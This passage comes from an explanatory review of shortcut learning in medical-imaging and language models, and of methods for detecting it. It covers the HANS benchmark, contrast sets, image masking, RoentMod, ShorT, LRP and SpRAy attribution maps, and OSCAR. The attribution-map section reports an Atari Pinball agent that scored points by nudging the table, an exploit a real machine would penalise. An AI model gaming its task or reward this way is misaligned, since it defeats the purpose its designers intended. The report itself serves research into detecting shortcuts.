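In the original collection, both models did worse among high-grade tumours but remained far better than chance, so grade alone cannot explain their performance there. In the outside collection, the model that predicted only TP53 performed close to chance. How well such models perform therefore depends on how strongly mutation and grade are correlated in the patients tested. For the same reason, a model can score higher on outside patients than in the original test without being any better at recognising the biomarker.

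Dividing patients by grade can also remove some of the signal that the model should use. If a mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation. Comparing only high-grade tumours would hide that effect, so even a model that had learned it correctly would score lower.

Another TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in the original collection but 0.36, which is worse than guessing, among those in the outside collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute the fall to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in the original collection and less frequent in the outside one. That could explain a low AUC across all grades, but grade varies little among high-grade tumours, so something else probably contributed, such as other features of the tissue or a small number of patients.

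One reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the models in the study. Dawood and colleagues then added models built on TITAN, a large network pre-trained on 330,000 slides with their pathology reports, and found the same pattern. The models in the table are built on TITAN. Another reviewer suspected that the results reflected differences between patient populations more than biology. Dawood and colleagues agreed that associations between biomarkers can vary between populations, and said that developers often ignore this.

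The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* also reports a comparison between the networks and a much simpler predictor, tumour grade alone. For some tasks, the networks scored just over 80% and grade alone scored around 75%. Like a partial-input baseline, this comparison doesn't show that the networks use grade. But a doctor who already knows the grade would gain only about five points from such a network, which is a better measure of its value than the 80%.

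*Assessing genotype-phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, a separate multicentre study, also found that predictions for various biomarkers depended considerably on tissue features associated with MSI, but it describes the use of these shared features, along with subtler ones specific to each biomarker, as efficient. Its model still reached an average AUC of 0.78 for BRAF on outside patients. Shared features may be good enough for choosing which patients to send for a laboratory test, but not for replacing the test, because the model is most likely to be wrong about patients whose BRAF and MSI statuses disagree.

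### Writing new examples

Regrouping works only if the test data contain enough examples in which the cue misleads. When they don't, researchers can write some. An early and influential case is HANS, a test for natural language inference. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models used three simple rules for accepting a hypothesis based on how its words match the premise.

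| Suspected rule: accept the hypothesis if it is | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Made only of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept |

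The training data favored such rules. In MNLI, 2,158 training examples supported the rule about shared words and only 261 contradicted it. A normal test set from the same source would also contain few contradicting examples.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. For each rule, half of the pairs had the answer the rule predicts and half had the opposite answer. To avoid testing vocabulary by accident, they chose verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the test needed. They also avoided absurd sentences, which a model could reject without comparing the two sentences.

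Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the suspected rule gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would give 50%.

This pattern is much more informative than a low average. A model that handles unusual sentences poorly might score around 50% on both halves, whereas a model that follows the rules should score near 100% on one half and near 0% on the other. But HANS cannot completely separate the rules from a general tendency to answer "entailment" for short, simple sentences, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from the premise. Similar sentences with little overlap would have been a useful control.

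McCoy and colleagues checked whether HANS was too hard. Online workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study, so HANS was harder for people as well. But the workers did about equally well when the right answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%), so they were not following the rules. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

The researchers also retrained the models with 30,000 additional examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set. Most models then did very well on HANS, so the original training data had been a large part of the problem. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added examples, the models improved on some of the omitted types but not others. BERT got 0% on one omitted type, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from similar sentences with the opposite answer.

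### Small edits that change the right answer

Researchers can test a model with two kinds of edits. The first changes an irrelevant cue but not the right answer, so the model's answer should stay the same. The second changes the right answer but keeps most of the wording, including any cues in it, so the model's answer should change. Srikanth and Rudinger made the second kind of edit when they rewrote premises.

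*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that anyone who makes a language dataset should routinely have experts alter test examples slightly so that a different answer becomes correct. The original example and its variants form a contrast set. In one task, a model must classify a sentence about two pictures as true or false. The original sentence is about two dogs of similar colour, and the variants change the number, the colours or the animal.

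Researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on every contrast set than on the original test data. On DROP, which requires arithmetic about a passage of text, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. For four of the datasets, the researchers also tested themselves on examples their teammates had written.

| Dataset | Task | Change in model's score | Change in people's score |
|---|---|---|---|
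| IMDb | Judging whether a film review is positive | −9.6 | −0.4 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Judging whether a statement supports a claim | −4.6 | −1.2 |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a passage refers to | −15.1 | −6.8 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause and effect to a new case | −15.2 | −3.0 |

People's scores also fell, most of all on Quoref, so at least some of the variants were harder than the originals, but the models' scores fell much further.

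Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right. For the task with two pictures, it was only 30.1%. The sets in that task had about three examples each, including the original, and the model got 76.4% of the originals and 61.1% of the variants right. If its errors were independent, it would get every example right in about 28% of the sets, so the low consistency adds little to what the fall in accuracy already showed.

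The experts wrote the variants without looking at any model's answers, because choosing examples that fool one model would tie the test to that model's quirks. This policy conflicts with the condition that most current models should do poorly on the test, but it seems better for diagnosis because nobody has to replace the test when a new model arrives. Most examples took one to three minutes each, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

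A failure on a contrast set shows that the model missed the experts' change, but not which cue it used instead. A pass shows even less, because the experts can try only a few of the possible changes. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets can reveal a fault but cannot confirm that a model is sound.

HANS and the first contrast sets tested models from 2020 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems. Their designs are still useful.

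### Covering part of an image

In medical images, the simplest edit is to cover the part that doctors need for a diagnosis. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers trained networks on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, labelled for five conditions. One version showed the whole image, one had the lungs covered, and one showed only the lungs. The other two replaced the outline of the lungs with a rectangle so that the networks couldn't use its shape as a cue.

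Networks trained and tested on chest X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For pneumonia, a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60. Something else outside the rectangle therefore helped to predict the disease. As a partial-input baseline, this result shows that cues were available.

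The evidence that networks rely on the area outside the lungs comes from those trained on whole images. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. For pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), they were near or below chance when only the lungs were visible. A radiology resident who examined some of the images found 2 of 35 cases when the lungs were covered, so the networks were probably not using signs that a doctor would recognise.

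The test is fairer for some conditions than for others. One of the five is an enlarged heart, which lies between the lungs, so an image of only the lungs removes the feature the network should use. Effusion collects around the lungs and may remain visible when they are covered. Pneumonia is inside the lungs, so covering them hides it, and the results for pneumonia are therefore the clearest evidence of a shortcut.

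Masks also make images unfamiliar. A network trained on whole X-rays has never seen two lungs on a black background, and may fail for that reason alone. Its internal activity suggests that this is a real concern. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern of activity as for whole images, the network averaged 0.90 when the lungs were covered, but 0.76 when only the lungs were visible.

The same study tested networks that detect glaucoma from 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, a hollow in the disc. Networks trained and tested with the disc covered had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when the mask was rectangular. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78. These results are what one would expect from networks without a shortcut.

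The researchers then asked whether the networks relied on disc size alone, which is not a sign of glaucoma. They enlarged the masks for only the healthy eyes or only the diseased ones. For the network that saw only the disc, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. The researchers call this a possible spurious correlation, and they are right to be cautious, because a larger mask reveals a ring of tissue around the disc and the network may have responded to that ring rather than to size. Still, the experiment shows why covering a region cannot rule out a shortcut inside it.

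### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Generative models allow more specific edits. *RoentMod* edits a real chest X-ray to add a disease described in a short text. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested disease was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%).

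The researchers used the tool to look for a shortcut between diseases. Hospital patients with one serious condition often have others, so a network might raise its estimate for every disease when it detects any sign of illness. They started with X-rays that had no recorded disease, added one disease, and measured how four existing networks' predictions for the other diseases changed.

All four networks raised their predictions for diseases that the researchers had not added. In ElixrB, a large pre-trained network, predictions of pneumonia or oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points, meaning that the edited image moved that far up the network's ranking of patients. Another, Ark+, was affected least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 points.

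Some of these changes may have been correct, because many of the edited images did show an enlarged heart. It appeared in 92% of the images to which the tool had added oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those to which it had added other diseases. Oedema and an enlarged heart often occur together in real patients, but the other cases probably reflect correlations that the image generator learned from its own training data, a fault it can share with the networks it is used to test.

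The results are more convincing for diseases that the edits rarely introduced by accident. The radiologists found few medically unrelated diseases in the edited images, yet adding oedema, for example, changed predictions of hernia. The RoentMod researchers acknowledge that even in these cases, the edits may have left traces that networks can detect but people cannot see.

A control edit can help separate these explanations. Researchers could run images through the same generator without asking for a disease, or with a harmless edit, and check whether the predictions still change. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar control when they swapped random patches as well as left-right markers.

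### Varying how strongly a model encodes a cue

Age and sex are difficult to edit because they affect the whole image and may also be medically relevant. Brown and colleagues therefore changed the models instead of the images, in a method they call shortcut testing, or ShorT.

A network can encode a cue without using it, as the first section explained, and Brown and colleagues' ordinary networks for detecting effusion show the difficulty. Nobody had trained them to estimate age, yet a probe could predict a patient's age from their internal activity to within 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. Their performance also varied with age. Both facts are compatible with a shortcut, but neither shows that the encoding caused the unequal performance. To test that, the researchers varied the encoding:

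1. They added a second output to the network, which predicts the patient's age.
2. They adjusted how the errors of this output affect training. A positive setting pushes the network's shared layers to encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes them to discard it. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, 125 in all.
3. They froze each network and trained a probe to predict age from its last internal layer. A smaller error means stronger encoding. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, which gave them a lower limit for comparison.
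4. They measured how much each network's performance varied with the patient's age.
5. They excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8, and calculated whether the rest became less fair as they encoded age more strongly.

Their measure of unfairness, called separation, comes from two logistic regressions. One estimates how the chance of detecting the condition changes with age among patients who have it, and the other how the chance of a false alarm changes among patients who do not. Separation, *s*, is the average size of the two coefficients. Over Δa years, performance changes by a factor of

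e^(s × Δa).

In the networks trained on data with a large age difference between patients with and without effusion, *s* averaged 0.0384. Over an age difference of ten years, this multiplies the odds of detection by e^0.384, or about 1.47, which is the 47% per decade in the first section. Because logistic regression describes changes in odds, the 47% is an increase in the odds of detection, not in the detection rate. If a network detects 80% of cases at one age, the odds are 4 to 1. A 47% increase raises them to about 5.9 to 1, or a detection rate of about 85%.

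In those networks, unfairness rose clearly as the networks encoded age more strongly (a correlation of −0.67, negative because a larger error means weaker encoding). Networks trained on data balanced by age showed no significant relationship (0.12, p = 0.22). The method therefore found the shortcut where the researchers had strengthened the correlation and not where they had removed it, which is good evidence that it works.

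The strength of the correlation between age and diagnosis was a poor guide to whether the test would find a shortcut. The test found a weak shortcut in the unaltered chest X-ray data, where patients with effusion were only about three years older on average than those without it. It found no significant shortcut in the skin data, where patients with acne were 18.6 years younger than the others.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether networks that detect an enlarged heart use race as a shortcut. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair (a correlation of 0.47, positive because a higher score here means stronger encoding). Some of the fairer networks performed as well as the original, so using race did not improve performance. For effusion, weaker encoding of age made networks slightly fairer but less accurate. Accuracy may have fallen because some of the information about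 age was medically useful, or because the training removed signs of disease along with signs of age, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Brown and colleagues also define a shortcut more narrowly than most researchers do. Because age can be a legitimate clue to disease, they count its use as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. A network could rely on age in a way that their fairness measure does not detect. ShorT can also give misleading results if the 25 settings do not change the encoding enough, or if some groups of patients are too small to measure fairness well. The test evaluates a way of training rather than one finished network, so a hospital that has bought a network without access to its training cannot run the test. Researchers need a record of the attribute for each patient, so they can test for age or race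 but not for a cue that nobody has recorded.

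## Can a shortcut be found when nobody suspects it?

Every test in the previous section requires someone to suspect a particular cue first. For example, somebody has to think of the left-right marker before swapping it. But a dataset can contain cues that nobody has thought of, like the inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency scans. To find such cues, researchers can examine what a trained model seems to use and look for anything odd, or have a computer search for patterns that a shortcut would leave behind.

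### Making an attribution map

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for its share in one output of a model. For a picture, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, with the most important pixels in the brightest colours. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit in the network passes its score back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

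R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j,

where R_j is the score of unit *j*, z_ij is the amount that unit *i* in the layer before contributed to *j*, and the sum over *k* covers all the units that fed *j*. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 10 for "horse", of which unit A contributed 6 and unit B contributed 4. A pixel that supplied half of A's input and a quarter of B's gets 3 + 1 = 4. The scores of all the pixels add up to the original 10.

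Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both had excellent test scores, including on horses. For one horse picture, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag with the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

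A map depends on the rule used to divide credit among the parts of a picture, so it suggests what a model relies on but doesn't prove it. The researchers therefore edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, but hardly affected the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

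They also mapped the decisions of a network that played the video game Atari Pinball better than people do. Once the network had trained for a long time, the maps assigned almost no relevance to the flippers. The researchers watched the games and found that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball crossed the switch repeatedly. A real pinball machine would have detected the nudging and ended the game.

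### Sorting thousands of maps

Examining maps one at a time is slow, and a few good-looking maps don't show that a model behaves well everywhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts many maps so that a person has to examine only a few groups:

1. Compute a map for every picture of interest, such as all the pictures of horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
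3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another, and link the similar ones.
4. Use spectral clustering to divide the linked maps into groups.
5. Have a person examine the groups and work out what each has in common.

Spectral clustering represents the links between maps as a matrix and calculates its eigenvalues. If the maps formed four groups with no links between the groups, the four smallest eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups have a few links between them, so these eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a jump after the fourth suggests that there are four groups.

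For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the remaining two, the maps highlighted the source tag. One of these groups held upright pictures and the other wide ones, probably because the tag falls in a different place in each format.

The researchers already knew about the tag from individual maps, so the shortcut that SpRAy found in the deep network is better evidence that it can find something new. They had inspected the network's maps for all 20 categories by hand and missed this shortcut, which involved aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so software had filled in the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and SpRAy produced a group of maps that highlighted it. Changing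 the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on the padding.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* extended SpRAy to larger collections by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering in two dimensions, so that people can see the groups. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives a simple example with handwritten digits, in which half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two groups, one based on colour and the other on shape.

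SpRAy assumes that a shortcut produces maps that resemble one another and differ from the rest. If every picture of a horse had carried the tag in the same corner, all the maps might have formed a single group, and the clustering would not have singled out the shortcut. A person who examined that group would still have seen the tag.

### Models trained without labels

The large pre-trained models that can spread a shortcut to many tools often learn from unlabelled data. An ordinary attribution map explains a label, which these models may not produce.

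Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, therefore explained the similarity between images instead. Such a model places two images close together in its representation if it treats them as similar. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image, so it can show that two X-rays count as similar because they contain matching shapes.

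They tested PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, with 2,597 chest X-rays from the NIH collection and 535 from a public COVID-19 collection. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19. It was right about every NIH scan, but in the COVID-19 collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not have the disease. According to BiLRP, the similarity in pairs of scans from infected patients came from written annotations that appeared in both images, which may explain these errors.

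The general-purpose model CLIP also relied on text. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner, while two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test of eight types of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people holding the fish. CLIP is trained to match images to text, and writing and faces often help with that, so Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data.

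The accuracy tests support the maps, but they are weak evidence that BiLRP finds cues nobody suspects. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had reported the logo on garbage trucks. DeGrave and colleagues had also shown that combining COVID-19 collections in this way creates shortcuts.

Another of their experiments is more surprising. They examined D2Neighbors, a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each new photograph with photographs of faultless products. Its score for a photograph *x* is

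f(x) = softmin_j ‖x − u_j‖²,

where the u_j are the faultless photographs, the double bars measure the difference in pixel values, and "softmin" is a smoothed version of the minimum. A high score means that no faultless photograph is similar to the new one.

The pixel maps mostly highlighted the defects, but they also gave some credit to the background. To find out why, the researchers converted each image into a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and back. This leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets LRP assign credit to the patterns. Much of the unexplained credit went to the finest patterns, which are irrelevant to the defects.

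The researchers then switched to a method of resizing photographs that improves image quality but removes some of this fine detail. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Pixel maps alone would have shown that the background mattered, but not what in the background mattered. Using an attribution method means assuming that its units are the right ones for describing the cue, and here pixels were not.

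### Concepts inside medical models

A shortcut cue can also appear in a different place in every image, as rulers do in photographs of skin. Doctors often place a ruler beside a suspicious mole, so a ruler predicts melanoma, but it may lie on any side of the mole and at any angle. Maps of the pixels the model relies on will then have little in common from one image to the next.

*Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of looking for such cues inside a network. Some internal units respond to a recognisable pattern, or concept, wherever it appears in an image. LRP works backwards from the output, so it scores these units before it reaches the pixels. SpRAy can group images by these scores, so two images with rulers in different places can still end up in the same group.

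The researchers used skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays, and electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Some of the cues were already in the data, such as rulers beside malignant moles and colourful plasters beside harmless ones. The researchers added others themselves, including a black circle like the view through a microscope, a timestamp, extra brightness, and one second of static noise.

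When researchers applied SpRAy to pixel maps from a network that detected melanoma, they found the black circle, which is always in the same place, but the images with rulers were scattered across the plot. Those images formed a group when the researchers used the scores of internal units instead.

They also grouped the internal units by how each contributed to decisions across many images. A few units stood apart from the rest, and the images they responded to most showed rulers or a bluish tint. DORA, a method that compares the patterns units respond to, picked out rulers and white hair.

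These methods look for outliers, on the assumption that a shortcut is an unusual part of a model's behaviour. The assumption failed for the planted timestamp and static noise, which were so dominant that the units detecting them did not clearly stand out. The extra brightness was also hard to see in the plot of units, although grouping the images revealed it. Doctors still have to judge each outlier, because it may reflect a rare sign of disease that the network is right to use.

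Each cue in the study was detected by at least one method. But the researchers knew which cues to expect, so they could tell when a method had failed and try another. Someone with an unfamiliar model would not know whether an unremarkable plot meant that there was no shortcut or that another method would have found one. The choice of method matters with other detectors too. Cajas and colleagues found that probes missed patients' race in chest X-ray representations, while clustering methods flagged it.

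Once somebody has found a few images with a suspicious cue, a computer can help find more. Pahde and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the internal activity for images with the cue from the activity for other images. This gives a direction **h** in the network's representation, and every other image gets the score

s = **h** · **a**(x),

where **a**(x) is the internal activity for image *x*. People check the images with the highest scores, correct the labels, and repeat the process. The result depends on which layer of the network supplies the activity. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the method worked in layers near the output and failed in earlier ones.

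### A test with planted cues

The horse tag and the aeroplane padding are cases where the search found a shortcut, and people tend not to publish searches that found nothing. To measure how often explanations reveal a shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know, and examiners who haven't been told about them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such a test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models estimated the stage of a child's bone development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified ten breeds of dog from photographs. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray labelled "pre-puberty" might carry the tag.

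They then checked that each model had really learned the shortcut. For a cue *c* linked to class *j*, the spurious score is

P(model answers *j* after *c* is added | model did not answer *j* before).

Suppose a model gives 1,000 untagged X-rays some label other than "pre-puberty". If 900 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the researchers add the tag, the model's score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The score directly measures how much a model relies on a cue, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation should show.

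They tested four kinds of attribution map, all based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The first shows the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image, usually black, to the real one. Guided Backpropagation sends only positive signals back through the network. They compared maps with a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

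They calculated three measures of reliability:

- Known spurious signal detection compares a spurious model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good. It applies when the user already suspects the cue and chooses images that contain it.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a spurious model's maps of untagged images with a normal model's maps of the same images. A high value is bad, because a user who sees only untagged images would notice nothing unusual.
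- The false alarm measure compares a normal model's maps of tagged images with a spurious model's maps of the same images. A high value is bad, because a harmless model would look guilty. A second version compares the normal model's maps with the ideal map of the tag.

For the tag in hand X-rays, the average results were as follows.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
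|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better (0.76) than those of spurious models (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

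Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not alert a user to an unknown cue. The cause-for-concern results support this most clearly for Guided Backpropagation, which produced highly similar maps for spurious and normal models. For the other three methods, the maps were only weakly similar. But a user with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with, and two normal models might also produce different maps. Comparing pairs of normal models would help show how much of the difference came from the shortcut.

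The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but struggled with the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the maps did. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, its results did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. The second kind ranks training images by their influence on a decision. When a spurious model was given a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images carried the tag, but a user has to choose a tagged test image to see this.

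### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

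| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that saw TCAV results clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when warned. People who saw the influential images gave a median rating of 3 in all four conditions.

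The result is slightly less discouraging than the researchers' summary suggests. People who received no warning but saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal one 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both models 4. The explanations may have made people more doubtful of the spurious model, though not enough to reject it. But medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, and people who had a warning but saw only predictions rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, which makes little sense.

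The horse tag was discovered under different conditions, so its discovery does not contradict these findings. The cause-for-concern measure covers a user who sees no images with the cue. A fifth of the horse images carried the tag, so someone who examined 20 random maps from that class would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one image with it. The tag was also small, visible and clearly unrelated to horses. Maps are much less likely to help with a rare cue, which may not appear in the sample, or with a cue such as blur, because the map may highlight the background without showing what is wrong with it.

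Adebayo and colleagues still recommend attribution maps for confirming a visible cue that the user already suspects. They suggest choosing images that contain the cue and making the map for the class linked to it. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models, so even confirming a suspected cue requires an edit like the one with the Ferrari.

### Signals that people cannot see in the maps

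A map may contain evidence of a shortcut that a person cannot recognise. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the study by replacing the human user with a classifier. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe, and faint noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. They then tested it on explanations from the other 60 models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

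The table shows the classifier's accuracy on dSprites, a collection of simple artificial shapes.

| Planted cue | Attribution maps | Maps of images from the cue's class, without the cue | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 85.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

The second column of results is the most relevant to an unknown cue. Even when the cue was missing from an image, the map usually contained enough information to identify the kind of model, but people often could not see that information.

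Using many models also fills a gap in the earlier test. The classifier had to find differences that held between the two kinds of model in general, so it could not rely on the ordinary variation between two training runs.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures as hard to interpret. In their artificial example, ideal maps scored 1.000 on the measure for known signals and maps of pure noise scored 0.965, a small difference for such unequal explanations. However, Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images scored close to zero on the same kind of similarity measure, so the criticism may not apply to their original numbers.

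The reply shows that the information exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find an unsuspected shortcut. The classifier learned from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on the cue. A hospital checking a network for unknown cues has no such models, and a classifier trained on stripes might not recognise the effects of a different cue. Simple shapes on a plain background are also much easier to analyse than X-rays.

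### Comparing the maps of three models

OSCAR, a method from December 2025, takes a middle course. The user has to name an attribute, such as patients' sex, but does not need to know which visible features reveal it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare the maps of three models:

- the test model, which they want to check
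- a model trained for the same task on data balanced by sex
- a model trained to recognise sex

They divide every image into the same regions, for example with a 16-by-16 grid, and rank the regions by their average score in the attribution map. For each model, they take the median rank of each region across all test images. If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex model's in ways that the balanced model's ranking does not.

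To measure this, they use the balanced model's ranks to predict the test model's ranks by linear regression, and keep the errors, e_test. They do the same for the sex model to get e_sex. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of errors:

ρ = corr(e_test, e_sex).

Suppose a model has to recognise blond hair. The balanced model ranks the hair high and the chin low. If the test model and the sex model both rank the chin much higher than the balanced model's ranking predicts, the chin contributes to a positive correlation.

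The researchers created a strong shortcut in photographs of celebrities by training the test model on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who were not blond, 25 blond men, and 25 women who were not blond. For a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was about 0.96. It was about 0.91 for chest X-rays, where they linked fluid around the lungs to sex in the same way, and 0.89 for brain scans, where they linked Alzheimer's disease to sex.

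They then made the training data gradually more balanced, until the smaller groups supplied 40% of the examples. The correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs. A probe's results changed much less. For the photographs, its AUC for predicting sex from the model's representation was 0.982 at the strongest imbalance and 0.972 with balanced data, although the balanced model treated the groups far more equally. OSCAR was therefore much better than a probe at distinguishing models that used the attribute from those that only encoded it.

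A correlation between maps is still indirect evidence. Achara and colleagues also reduced the influence of the regions their method had linked to sex and increased that of regions linked to the task. In the photographs, the ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to the wrong places, it averaged 21.1%, which is good evidence that the method had found regions that mattered. For the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with another type of network it fell slightly.

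The X-ray shortcut seemed to be spread across the image, and the researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of it. If so, OSCAR can confirm that a model uses the patient's sex but does little to show how.

OSCAR assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image. Cropped faces and chest X-rays meet this condition, and the researchers aligned the brain scans by computer to meet it. Wildlife photographs would not meet it, because a bobcat can be anywhere in the frame. OSCAR depends on the quality of the attribution maps. Because it averages over a whole dataset, it can miss a shortcut that affects only a small group of images. It needs labels to train the sex model and balance the data, so it cannot discover an attribute that nobody has recorded.

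### Cues that networks learn first

Some automatic searches need neither labels for the cue nor maps for a person to examine. They exploit a finding by Hermann and colleagues, among others, that networks tend to favour features that are easy to extract. If the shortcut is easier than the intended solution, a network with little capacity or little training will probably learn the shortcut and not much else.

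*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* applies this idea with a small network. If such a network can solve a difficult task on some of the examples, it is probably using a shortcut there. A larger network can then learn mainly from the other examples.

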